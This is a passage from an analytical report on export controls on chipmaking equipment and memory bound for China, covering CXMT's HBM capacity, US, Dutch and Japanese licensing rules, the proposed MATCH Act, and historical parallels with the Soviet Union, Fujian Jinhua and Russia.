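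A rough calculation supports the doubters. SemiAnalysis forecasts, in figures Epoch AI also uses, that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 55,000 a year later. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a wafer to a finished accelerator, so about 385,000 wafers would go into accelerators finished in 2027. If each wafer holds 500 HBM dies and the yield is 25%, CXMT could make about 6 million eight-layer stacks from them. At 24 GB each, those stacks would have about 70% of the capacity of the whole foreign stockpile. That is a large improvement on 2026, but Huawei plans to use up to 288 GB, or twelve such stacks, in each 960DT, and Cambricon, Alibaba and others also want some of the supply.

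Yield is the most important uncertainty in this estimate. At SK Hynix's 70%, the same wafers would give about 17 million stacks, and China's shortage would be much smaller. CXMT has already sent customers a version of its HBM with changes meant to raise yields. But a new process seldom goes from 25% to 70% in a year, and CXMT's HBM has been delayed before.

Ordinary memory also competes with HBM for CXMT's wafers. CXMT's net profit was about 46% of its third-quarter revenue, and almost all of it came from conventional chips. Every wafer it moves to HBM at a 25% yield probably costs it money, so the pace may depend on how hard Beijing pushes. The world market will not help much either. ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* reports that SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030. SK Hynix profits from scarcity, so it has a reason to predict a shortage,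 but Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, is also cutting the memory in its next flagship because of cost and supply.

The shortage in China will therefore probably ease in 2027 but continue into 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's main constraint to start shifting by 2028 from HBM supply to the weaker performance of its chips.

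## How governments deny chipmaking equipment

The United States restricts sales of chipmaking equipment to China through several rules, each with its own conditions, and a sale that meets none of them is legal. The Chinese chipmaker CXMT bought years' worth of machines in 2024 because it expected the United States to blacklist it. In September 2025 it had not been blacklisted and could still buy American tools, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Netherlands and Japan have their own rules, which partly overlap with the American ones.

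### What triggers each rule

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the US Commerce Department its power over exports, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules. The Bureau restricts a sale by requiring the seller to apply for a licence, and it announces in advance whether it will normally refuse. It seldom forbids a sale outright.

Item controls apply to machines that fit the technical descriptions in the Bureau's Commerce Control List. Such a machine may need a licence for export to China, whoever the buyer is. Sellers can apply this rule easily because they know their own products. Its main weakness is the technical threshold, which can miss capable machines. ASML's immersion scanners fell outside the October 2022 rule because the rule's formula rated their resolution as coarser than it is.

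Exporters need a licence to send American goods to the foreign firms and organisations named on the Entity List. The list does not cover firms that the US Bureau of Industry and Security has not named, even if they are related to listed firms. In November 2020 Huawei, which was on the list, sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government and reportedly transferred research teams with it. The Bureau did not list Honor, which could then work with American suppliers again.

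End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. Under the October 2022 rule, an American supplier needs a licence for almost anything it knows will help make advanced chips in China. The rule restricts a supplier less if it does not know, so buyers have a reason to understate how advanced their chips are. The Chinese memory maker CXMT reportedly recalculated the dimensions of its chips so that they fell outside the rule.

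The Bureau can settle such doubts by writing to individual companies to say that a certain shipment needs a licence. Lawyers call these "is-informed" letters. They are the Bureau's fastest tool because they take effect immediately and the Bureau need not publish them, but they bind only the companies that receive them.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department sent such letters about two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, says Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were probably among the recipients. The operator's website lists 28/22 nm technology for one of the plants, Fab 6 in Shanghai, but Reuters' sources said engineers had been developing a 7 nm process there since 2025 with help from the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. A seller relying on the website would not have learned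 of this work. McGuire told Reuters that the letters would have an effect only if they also covered shipments from the American toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. Hua Hong may also be able to replace the American tools with foreign or Chinese ones.

The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad. For example, a deposition machine built in the Netherlands contains chips that were almost certainly made with American machines or design software. The United States can therefore treat the whole machine as subject to its law and require the Dutch maker to get an American licence before shipping it to China. In 2020 the Bureau used the rule to stop foreign foundries from making chips for Huawei with American equipment. In December 2024 it applied the rule to chipmaking tools but exempted the Netherlands and Japan. Nearly every modern machine contains chips, so the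 rule could reach almost all of them, and its main gaps are exemptions that American officials chose to make.

Governments also coordinate through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that replaced the West's Cold War export-control committee. Members agree on lists of sensitive goods, and each then makes its own licensing decisions. EUV scanners are listed, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to ship one to China. The arrangement is a poor way to impose new limits on China because every change to the lists needs the consent of all members, including Russia, and no member has to refuse a sale.

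The Netherlands and Japan have therefore added newer controls to their national lists. Since July 2023, Japanese firms have needed licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Since September 2023, ASML has needed one to export its NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners, and a year later the Dutch government added two older models. The lists name types of machine without singling out China, and officials judge each application, so two Chinese fabs can get different answers about the same scanner. In June, Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the government shared its partners' security concerns but preferred judging each application to refusing whole countries (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*).

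### The steps since 2019

| When | What governments did | What stayed open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | The Netherlands withheld the licence ASML needed to ship EUV scanners to China | Immersion scanners |
| October 2022 | The US restricted tools for advanced fabs in China and barred Americans from supporting those fabs | Dutch and Japanese machines and engineers |
| January 2023 | The US, Japan and the Netherlands reached an unpublished understanding on aligning their controls | Sales until the Japanese and Dutch rules took effect that July and September |
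| October 2023 | The US extended its controls to older immersion scanners bound for advanced fabs | The same scanners for fabs that declared older nodes |
| December 2024 | The US applied the foreign direct product rule to tools, restricted HBM and listed 140 more Chinese entities | Exempt allies, and unlisted firms such as CXMT |
| September 2025 | The US extended its lists to companies that listed firms own by half or more | Everything, because the US suspended the rule that November |
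| December 2025 | The US ended its open-ended permissions for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC plants in China | Shipments under yearly licences |
| April 2026 | The US sent letters halting some shipments to two Hua Hong plants | Foreign and Chinese suppliers |

American toolmakers had to obey the October 2022 rule about nine months before their Japanese competitors faced similar limits, and almost eleven months before ASML did. The American firms complained that this was unfair, and their complaint became one of the main arguments for new legislation.

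The permissions that ended in December 2025 were a concession to allies. Samsung and SK Hynix make a large part of their memory chips in China, and in 2023 the Commerce Department named their plants there "validated end users", which let them import some controlled American tools without separate licences. It has since replaced this status with an annual licence covering 2026. The Bureau said in 2025 that it did not intend to license upgrades or expansion at such plants, but The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips* reported that both firms were working on upgrades. Samsung is converting its Xi'an plant to 286-layer flash memory and aims for 40,000 wafers a month by December 2027. Both companies say they are consulting Washington closely, but it is not public how much of the equipment the Bureau has licensed.

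The uncertainty has a downside for the United States too. *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the two companies began testing etching machines from the Chinese firm AMEC about two years ago as a hedge. Samsung denies having tested them for its plant in China. AMEC was on the American list of validated end users until December 2024, so for years it could buy some controlled parts and tools more easily than most Chinese firms.

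### Where denial leaks

When an export control takes months to prepare, buyers can use that time to stock up. The Dutch government announced its controls on immersion lithography equipment in March 2023, and they took effect in September. According to the Congressional Research Service, the process of drafting a US rule can alert firms that it is coming, and general licences may let some sales continue after it takes effect. Chinese buyers used similar warning to stock up on Samsung's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024.

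While governments were tightening export rules, China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and about 40% in 2024. Some of this increase came from stockpiling, but Chinese firms were also building many fabs for older chips, and in 2023 other customers postponed orders, which moved Chinese buyers up the queue.

Two figures circulate for China's share of ASML's 2025 sales. The 33% figure covers only new machines, while the 29.1% that Zhang gives also includes service and upgrades. ASML sold about €24.5 billion of new machines that year, and 33% of that is €8.1 billion. Its total revenue was €32.7 billion, and 29.1% of that is €9.5 billion. The difference of about €1.4 billion should be what Chinese customers paid for service and upgrades, and it is close to outside estimates of ASML's service revenue in China.

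The company expects China to provide about 20% of its total sales in 2026. The comparable earlier figure is 29.1%, since the 40% for 2024 counts only machine sales. Part of the decline comes from faster growth in sales elsewhere, so Chinese purchases have fallen by less than the drop in share suggests.

Tools for older nodes are harder to police than early purchases. The same immersion scanner can print car chips or AI processors, and China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, according to the Hindustan Times. A government that blocks only advanced fabs therefore has to know which fabs are advanced. For example, Hua Hong's Fab 6 was able to develop a 7 nm process for months before the United States acted.

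Parts also leaked, since Japanese vendors could still supply Chinese toolmakers after American firms had to stop. Subsidiaries are another possible route. In 2025 the Congressional Research Service reported that the Justice Department had been investigating since 2022 whether Applied Materials, one of the largest American suppliers, sold equipment to SMIC, the best-known Chinese buyer, through a South Korean subsidiary.

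Of the ways around its controls, the United States has tried hardest to close off purchases through unlisted affiliates. In September 2025 the Bureau added several Chinese firms to the Entity List and accused some of them of supplying controlled machines to SMIC. Later that month it issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List and two other blacklists to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms. The Bureau counts indirect ownership and adds the stakes together, so the rule covers a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another. If the two owners face different restrictions, the stricter ones apply, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). A seller that cannot find out who owns its customer may have to apply for a licence.

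The rule would not have covered a sale like Honor's, where the listed firm gives up its shares. It would have made new front companies less useful and covered many existing subsidiaries at once, but it was in force for only about six weeks.

### What China does in return

China's strongest reply is to restrict raw materials, because it dominates the supply of several that foreign industry needs. Since August 2023 its exporters have needed licences to sell gallium and germanium abroad. Manufacturers use these in radar chips, fast transistors, optical fibre and infrared lenses. In September 2024 China added antimony, which is used in ammunition and flame retardants. On 3 December 2024, one day after the United States announced new rules on chipmaking tools and memory, China banned selling all three metals to American buyers. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a wider trade truce.

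Rare earths have given China more leverage. These metals are essential to the strong magnets in motors, missiles and precision machinery, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets made with them. The United States then told suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It dropped that requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for American firms.

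In October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule came out, China announced a much broader control on rare earths. Under a provision similar to the US foreign direct product rule, foreign companies would need Beijing's permission to export some goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value. Weeks later, the United States and China reached a truce in Busan, South Korea. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and China suspended its restrictions on rare earths, according to *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

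The truce was due to end in November 2026, but the two sides have extended it by two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the rule comes back into force unless the Bureau acts again. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China has also suspended, for two more months, its ban on sending goods with military uses to 16 American organisations.

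Retaliation has worked against only a small part of the American controls. The United States withdrew or suspended two measures that were only weeks old, but it has kept the main restrictions on tools from 2022, 2023 and 2024. Retaliation may have had a larger effect than this, because the Congressional Research Service also cites reports that the Bureau held back new measures during the tariff talks, and people outside the government cannot tell how many.

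### What the MATCH Act would change

Members of Congress from both parties now want to put equipment controls into law. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would cover certain machines anywhere in China and nearly all American-linked goods for certain Chinese firms. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and four senators, two from each party, introduced it in the Senate on 13 April.

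The countrywide ban in the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), as introduced, covers machines that China cannot yet replace. A Chinese alternative counts only if Chinese firms make enough of it to meet 75% of demand in China and a foreign chipmaker would be at least as willing to use it as the market leader's machine. Regardless of this test, the ban also covers all immersion DUV scanners, machines that etch and fill the vertical connections in HBM, cryogenic etching machines and equipment for depositing cobalt. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, are exempt, but new ones are not.

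The bill's other part names SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei. It covers all their plants, whatever node they run, as well as their subsidiaries and affiliates and all Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. It would write much of the suspended Affiliates Rule into law for these firms, and would also cover their partners in joint ventures and joint research. The exemption for foreign-owned fabs appears only in the countrywide part, so the bill, read literally, could cut off a foreign company's plant in China if the company had a joint development agreement with, say, SMIC.

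For allied countries the bill sets a timetable:

1. On the day it becomes law, American officials start negotiating with the governments of supplier countries.
2. Within 60 days they give Congress a list of the machines and plants it covers.
3. Within 90 days they brief Congress on the negotiations.
4. Within 150 days they certify for each country either that it has adopted equivalent controls or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would harm US security.
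5. For countries in the second group, the Commerce Department extends American controls to their machines, or to the American components inside them.

Officials can postpone the fourth step once, by up to 90 days, if the country is already taking concrete steps, which brings the total to about eight months. The last step relies on an unusually broad claim of jurisdiction, covering any foreign product with more than zero percent American content and any product with a chip that was presumably designed or made using American technology. It would be hard to argue that a scanner with over 100,000 components falls outside that claim.

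The MATCH Act's sponsors say that the present rules have two gaps. Listed firms can buy through front companies and subsidiaries, and allied companies can sell and service equipment that American firms may not. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Ricketts says that this "puts American companies last". McGuire, who supports the bill, points out that chipmaking equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China and Japan's second largest. Both gaps are real, as Honor and the 2023 delay show, but the announcement doesn't estimate how many AI chips China would lose if they were closed.

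ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says the most important part of the bill is matching Dutch and Japanese controls to American ones. It also stresses that the bill would write the controls into statute, so no later administration could undo them without Congress. That matters more after 2025, when the administration gave up two controls in return for rare earths. Statutory controls would also leave American negotiators with less to offer the next time China withholds magnets.

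### Objections from allies and from Beijing

The Dutch government objects to Washington deciding for it, though it does not dispute that uncontrolled exports would be dangerous. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that extraterritorial measures "are unacceptable between partners", according to Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). Germany and the European Commission have also objected. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that the Dutch aim was to stop the bill from passing.

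European lawmakers also complain of a double standard, because the United States has allowed some American AI chips into China while trying to block Dutch machines. The complaint is weaker than it was a few months ago, because Nvidia has stopped selling its licensed H200 in China and a companion to the MATCH Act would block more advanced chips. Alignment is also harder because European governments worry more about Russia than about China, which makes American appeals to shared security less persuasive.

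ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would speed up China's work on rival machines. The Hindustan Times article agrees and adds that a countrywide ban would also do harm outside AI, by stopping Chinese firms from expanding production of 28 nm and older memory chips, which carmakers and electronics firms everywhere buy. This is the bill's most serious trade-off. Its supporters accept it because a plant that makes ordinary chips, such as Fab 6, can switch to advanced ones without buying a different kind of scanner.

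China's commerce ministry said in April that it would study the bill and take whatever countermeasures it considered necessary. Earlier that month Beijing had issued regulations that let it freeze assets, restrict trade and impose fines when foreign companies help enforce foreign laws it regards as overreaching. ASML is the obvious target because it employs engineers and has several hundred machines in China, and obeying an American order to stop servicing those machines could break Chinese law. In its 2025 annual report, ASML had already warned of "conflicting regulations and legal liabilities".

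### Where the bill stands

As of 4 December 2026, the MATCH Act is close to becoming law. The Senate put it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with two bills on finished chips. The leaders of both chambers then agreed to include all three in the final version. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval. Both chambers still have to vote on the final version, and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

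The administration could still object to the MATCH Act. By early November, officials had given technical advice on the bill but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Last year, Nvidia lobbied with White House support and kept a chip bill out of the defence package while the two chambers were settling their differences. The MATCH Act has just got through that stage. A scandal over Nvidia's dealings with a Singapore firm increased support for the bill in November, although it restricts machines, not Nvidia's chips.

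Negotiators made one important concession to toolmakers. Under the April text, servicing at the named firms' plants required a licence, which officials had to refuse. Servicing included remote software updates, training and troubleshooting. Eastland reports that the final version requires companies to get American permission to service restricted tools but does not ban it outright. The effect on SMIC's scanners, which ASML's engineers help to keep accurate, would depend on how the Commerce Department handles each application. A later administration could be stricter or more lenient without going back to Congress.

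If the president signs the bill in the second half of December and the timetable has not changed, allies will have until the second half of May 2027, or until August with the postponement. Chinese fabs could use that time to buy more immersion scanners. They imported about 179 in 2024 and 2025, or 7.5 a month. At that rate they would import about 37 more in five months or 60 in eight, adding 11% to 17% to the 343 they had imported by early 2026. The real number is likely to be lower because their purchases have slowed this year and the Dutch government can refuse licences for some models. The bill's drafters expected a rush, since officials who ask for the postponement must tell Congress what they are doing to prevent stockpiling.

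## Earlier cases of denial

Governments have withheld chips and chipmaking machines from rivals before. Western countries tried to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union for more than 40 years. In 2018 the United States cut off the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua, and in 2022 Russia lost access to the foreign factories that made its best processors. All three targets fell behind or stayed behind, but each also had other problems, so it is hard to say how much denial contributed.

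### The Soviet Union under CoCom

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. By the 1980s its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They kept common lists of arms, nuclear goods and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as computers and chipmaking equipment. A panel of the US National Academies wrote in 1987 that the controls aimed to deny the Soviet bloc this technology, or at least delay its access.

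The Soviet Union built its own chip industry in Zelenograd, near Moscow, an idea Asia Times credits to Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two American engineers who had defected. The industry mostly copied, and the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) found that American chips were the model for many, and probably most, Soviet microprocessors. A government white paper sent out with *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985) describes how Soviet engineers copied Intel's 8080A processor and kept its number, calling theirs the KR580IK80A.

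Copies arrive late because the copier has to wait for the original, work out the circuit and adapt the design to its own factory. The copies that the CIA could date came four to seven years after the American originals. Transistor counts double about every two years, so a copy that arrives six years late has about an eighth as many transistors as the newest chips.

The white paper predicted that copying would become harder still, since engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and then master the processing steps behind them. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* says that copying a dense chip depends more on the factory than on anything visible in the chip. American firms needed a long time to reproduce their own products in foreign subsidiaries, even with full access to the process and the equipment.

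Soviet agencies therefore sought the equipment too. The white paper counts more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment that reached the Soviet Union between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, some of it legally. In one year in the early 1970s, illegal purchases included 99 diffusion furnaces, 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 10 mask aligners, the forerunners of today's scanners. Much of this trade went through front companies. Richard Mueller, a West German dealer, reportedly had more than 75 of them at one point.

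The United States knew an unusual amount about this programme because a KGB officer, code-named Farewell, gave internal documents to the French in 1981. In the early 1980s, Soviet military industries made more than 3,500 requests a year for particular Western items, and collectors fully or partly met about a third of them. The white paper cited this as a sign that Western controls and counterintelligence were working. This is weak evidence, because the other requests stayed open and collectors could meet them later.

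### How far behind the Soviet Union was

American agencies estimated the gap several times. The earliest figure in the table comes from a 1983 intelligence estimate, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*. The latest comes from the National Academies' *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology*, a follow-up study that used intelligence available at the end of 1990.

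| Date | Field | Soviet lag | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1983 | Technology for future weapons | About 5 years, up to 15 in some areas of computing | CIA |
| November 1984 | Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years | CIA |
| November 1984 | Random-access memory | 3 to 5 years | CIA |
| September 1985 | Microelectronics as a whole | 4 to 6 years, down from 10 to 12 in the mid-1970s | White paper |
| 1987 | Most dual-use technology | 5 to 10 years, not closing | National Academies |
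| End of 1990 | Most key technologies | At least 5 to 10 years | National Academies |

The white paper and the 1987 study seem to disagree about whether the gap was closing, but they cover different things. Soviet microelectronics probably caught up somewhat in the late 1970s, when factories began using the smuggled machines. The white paper was also meant to warn the West about losing technology, so its writers had a reason to stress Soviet success.

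These figures, or at least the CIA's, measure the time between the first American product and its first Soviet equivalent, so they leave out quantity. The CIA thought that counting volume and quality would add several years to the gap. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, which would be roughly 60,000 to 600,000 chips. Low output also slowed learning, because a factory finds out sooner which steps ruin chips when it makes millions of them.

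The shortage mainly affected civilians. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects, while factories and allied countries had to wait.

### How much of the gap CoCom caused

An early CIA memo credited CoCom and separate American rules with keeping the machines for mass-producing integrated circuits out of the Soviet Union. It predicted that even if the embargo ended, the Soviet Union might use modern Western equipment and know-how to make a computer suitable for economic planning by 1975, but that this would still be a copy of one American industry had mastered in 1964.

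One Soviet factory shows that production could fail even without an embargo. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union bought a complete plant from a Japanese firm to make plated-wire memory, an older technology that stores data in magnetically coated wires. The firm handed over the plant in Yerevan, Armenia, in December 1976, with full documentation and a capacity of 120 million bits a year. In its first 18 months, the plant made fewer than 8 million bits, less than 5% of its capacity. The CIA attributed this to the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. The technology was also nearly obsolete, as the Japanese firm had stopped making plated-wire memory itself in the year of the handover.

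Most of the causes the CIA listed for the computer gap were features of the Soviet system. Managers had quotas to meet and little to gain from risky innovations. Secrecy kept engineers from learning what others had already done, and design institutes sometimes designed products that the factories could not make. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study of Soviet technology policy, describes five large experiments in managing innovation within about ten years, so Soviet leaders evidently saw the problem too.

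The historian Chris Miller, author of *Chip War* (2022), stresses demand. He told Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US in the Chip Cold War* that the United States had a vast civilian market, which gave its chipmakers scale and money for research. Soviet chipmakers sold mainly to the military and had neither. The CIA also ensured that many of the American chips the Soviets obtained for copying were faulty.

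CoCom still had some effect. *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 National Academies report, concluded that controls slowed Soviet acquisitions and raised their price. It found that most of the benefit came from controlling a narrow range of goods, including advanced machines for making dense chips. A few of the right machines could make a large difference. In 1983 and 1984 the Soviet Union illegally bought Japanese milling machines with Norwegian controllers and used them to mass-produce quieter propellers, which made its submarines harder to track.

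Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, are more pessimistic. They argue that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and that such controls expand over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. Both views fit the record, since the Soviet Union obtained a great deal of Western technology and still remained behind. The best explanation is that central planning kept it behind, while CoCom made each attempt to catch up slower and more expensive. Nobody can say how many years of the lag CoCom caused, because there was no similar planned economy outside the embargo for comparison.

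### Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese firm, spent more than $5 billion on a DRAM plant in Jinjiang. It had no manufacturing process of its own and relied on UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, to develop one. The American memory maker Micron accused both companies of stealing its designs.

The US Commerce Department announced on 29 October 2018 that it was putting Jinhua on the Entity List, and the Justice Department brought criminal charges against Jinhua and UMC within days. American toolmakers withdrew the engineers who were installing and tuning their machines, and UMC suspended its work on the project. Miller writes in *Chip War* that production stopped within months.

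Jinhua is the clearest case of denial stopping a fab quickly, but it was unusually easy to stop. Its plant had not reached volume production, so it depended on outsiders to get the machines working. By contrast, SMIC already knew how to run its machines when American engineers left its advanced fabs in 2022, and it went on to develop a better process. Jinhua also lost its source of technology at the same time, so the missing engineers and machines were not the only cause.

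CXMT is a rough comparison for Jinhua. It also started in 2016, built on technology from the bankrupt German memory maker Qimonda, and stayed off the Entity List. By 2026 it had 9% of world DRAM revenue. Some of the difference between the two firms probably comes from Jinhua's listing, but one pair of firms is not enough to tell how much, and nobody knows whether Jinhua's process would have worked.

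Jinhua survived, though denial seems to have set it back about five years and ended any chance of rivalling CXMT. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. A judge in San Francisco acquitted Jinhua in 2024, but it stayed on the Entity List. By late 2024 the Asian trade press was reporting that Jinhua was selling DDR4, an older type of memory, at steep discounts.

### Russia since 2022

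Russia had hardly any advanced chip production to lose. Its main chipmaker, Mikron in Zelenograd, makes chips at 90 nm, which TSMC reached in 2004, and at coarser nodes. A second firm, Angstrem-T, bought an old production line from the American chipmaker AMD and went bankrupt in 2019. U.S. sanctions imposed in 2016 hurt the firm, but the project had already suffered long delays.

The Russian firms Baikal Electronics and MCST designed the country's most modern processors, but Taiwan's TSMC made them, at nodes as fine as 28 nm and 16 nm. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to Russia, Taiwan joined the sanctions, and TSMC stopped supplying both firms. No Russian fab could take over production.

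Russian engineers have since built a lithography machine of their own. The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center developed it with Planar, a firm in Belarus. The machine has a resolution of 350 nm, about what Intel used for processors in the mid-1990s. The developers planned a 130 nm version for 2026. Even if that version works well, it would not print the chips that Mikron already makes on imported equipment.

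The effect on weapons has been much smaller. In 2022 researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems and found at least 450 types of foreign component, most of them from American companies. Many were ordinary parts that any electronics distributor sells. Traders in Hong Kong, mainland China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates have kept supplying Russia with such parts. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of goods useful on the battlefield were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions.

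Chips for missiles are easy to smuggle because missiles need few of them. If a missile contains 100 foreign chips, 1,000 missiles need 100,000, many of them so small that dozens fit in a matchbox. The Soviet Union also benefited from how easy chips were to smuggle. American officials estimated that up to 100 million integrated circuits a year may have reached the Soviet bloc through trading companies. Smuggling enough AI accelerators for a large data centre is harder, since the buyer needs tens of thousands of expensive boards and the servers to go with them.

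### Where China differs

The Soviet Union and Russia could both get finished chips but could not build a modern industry to make them. China is better off in almost every area that held them back.

Chinese chipmakers have the civilian market that Soviet firms lacked. CXMT alone made a profit of about $20 billion in the first nine months of 2026, enough to pay for a large 5 nm fab. China's engineers are also far less isolated than Soviet engineers were. Many have studied or worked abroad, and Liang Mong-song, who led SMIC's work on advanced processes, came from TSMC and Samsung. Foreign suppliers have trained many others on their machines.

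China also owns far more equipment than the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union collected its 2,500 machines over about a decade, many of them without the makers' support. Chinese firms had openly bought nearly 1,400 machines from ASML alone by the end of 2023.

China is in a worse position than the Soviet Union was in one respect. In 1987 the Academies' panel worried that more and more countries could supply advanced technology, so a Soviet buyer refused in one country could try another. Only ASML makes EUV scanners, and a front company like Mueller's would have great difficulty buying one and keeping it running.

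Denying China chipmaking equipment also costs the countries that do it more than CoCom cost its members. The Soviet bloc bought less than 1% of American exports in 1985, according to the National Academies, whereas China bought about 40% of ASML's machines by value in 2024. Lind and Mastanduno's warning about defection therefore applies more strongly to a bill as broad as the MATCH Act.

China's gap looks much like the Soviet one when measured by first delivery. SMIC's N+3 process, which reached the market in late 2025, is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, which entered volume production in 2020. That lag of about five years is within the four to six years that the CIA estimated for Soviet microprocessors in 1984. The CIA added several years to the Soviet figure to account for low volume and poor quality. How much to add for China depends on how many good chips its fabs can make, and increasingly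 on whether they can make them with Chinese machines.

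## China's own chipmaking machines

Chinese firms now make machines for almost every step of chipmaking. Many are good enough for older generations of chips, but not yet for SMIC's most advanced ones. Nikkei found in 2025 that SMIC still made its 7 nm chips on foreign tools it had acquired before the export controls. SMIC wants to make them entirely on Chinese equipment, and Nikkei's sources said Chinese chipmakers would temporarily accept lower quality and efficiency to do so.

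### What Chinese toolmakers can supply

Naura of Beijing is China's largest toolmaker and, according to Nikkei, the sixth-largest in the world. It sells machines for etching, deposition and cleaning, and furnaces that grow thin oxide layers on wafers. AMEC of Shanghai mainly makes etching machines, and Piotech of Shenyang mainly makes machines that deposit thin films. The combined revenue of China's five largest toolmakers rose 473% from 2019 to 2024, or about 42% a year.

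Most of the detail on individual steps comes from a December 2025 Reuters report, which SoylentNews reproduced at length, and from CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

| Step | How far Chinese makers have got |
| --- | --- |
| Cleaning and photoresist removal | About 50% of the Chinese market, led by Naura |
| Furnaces | Naura has a reported 60% of those for SMIC's 28 nm chips |
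| Etching and thin films | About 40% of the Chinese market |
| Inspection and measurement | Some foreign tools replaced, but KLA still leads |
| Immersion lithography | About five scanners planned for 2026 |
| EUV lithography | A prototype with no working chips reported |

Naura's etchers were working at 14 nm by late 2025, and SMIC was testing them on a 7 nm line, according to Reuters' sources. GDN Online, which carried the same story, also reported that Naura supplies etchers for memory chips with more than 300 layers. The 7 nm test is an early milestone and does not show that SMIC trusts the etchers with the layers where a small error ruins the chip.

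Chinese etching machines have advanced quickly, partly because chipmakers help the vendors. A Naura engineer told Nikkei that chipmakers pass on the data, recipes and settings from their foreign machines so that Chinese vendors can tune their own. Chinese firms also buy foreign machines just to take them apart. Sharing data is less useful for lithography because, as @lithos_graphein notes, fabs cannot see all the data that their ASML scanners generate.

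Inspection is difficult for a different reason, which is that fabs are slow to trust a newcomer's machines. A fab can judge a new etcher by measuring the wafers it produces, but it has to check a new inspection machine against a better one or wait to see which chips fail. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, notes that China's toolmakers now outsell KLA in etching and deposition, but this is a weak comparison because KLA earns most of its money from inspection.

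### How much of a Chinese fab is Chinese

Estimates of Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market vary with what they count. The share was 10% to 15% before the controls, according to the CSIS commentary. In his earlier study for CSIS, Gregory Allen calculated that Chinese toolmakers received 9.6% of what customers in China spent on equipment in 2023, and cited an estimate of 15% from the research firm Bernstein. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) gives about 25% for 2024 and 35% for 2025.

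A jump from 9.6% to 25% in one year is hard to believe, so these figures probably measure different things. Wang describes a share of installed tools. If that means the number of machines, a cheap cleaning tool counts as much as a scanner that costs tens of millions of dollars. The rise from 25% to 35% is more reliable because both figures come from the same series.

China may well have missed the 30% target in Made in China 2025, the industrial plan Beijing published in 2015, although CSIS says the 35% exceeds it. As Allen describes the plan's technical roadmap, the target applied only to equipment for chips between 20 nm and 14 nm. The recent gains probably came mostly from tools for older chips, as CSIS also says.

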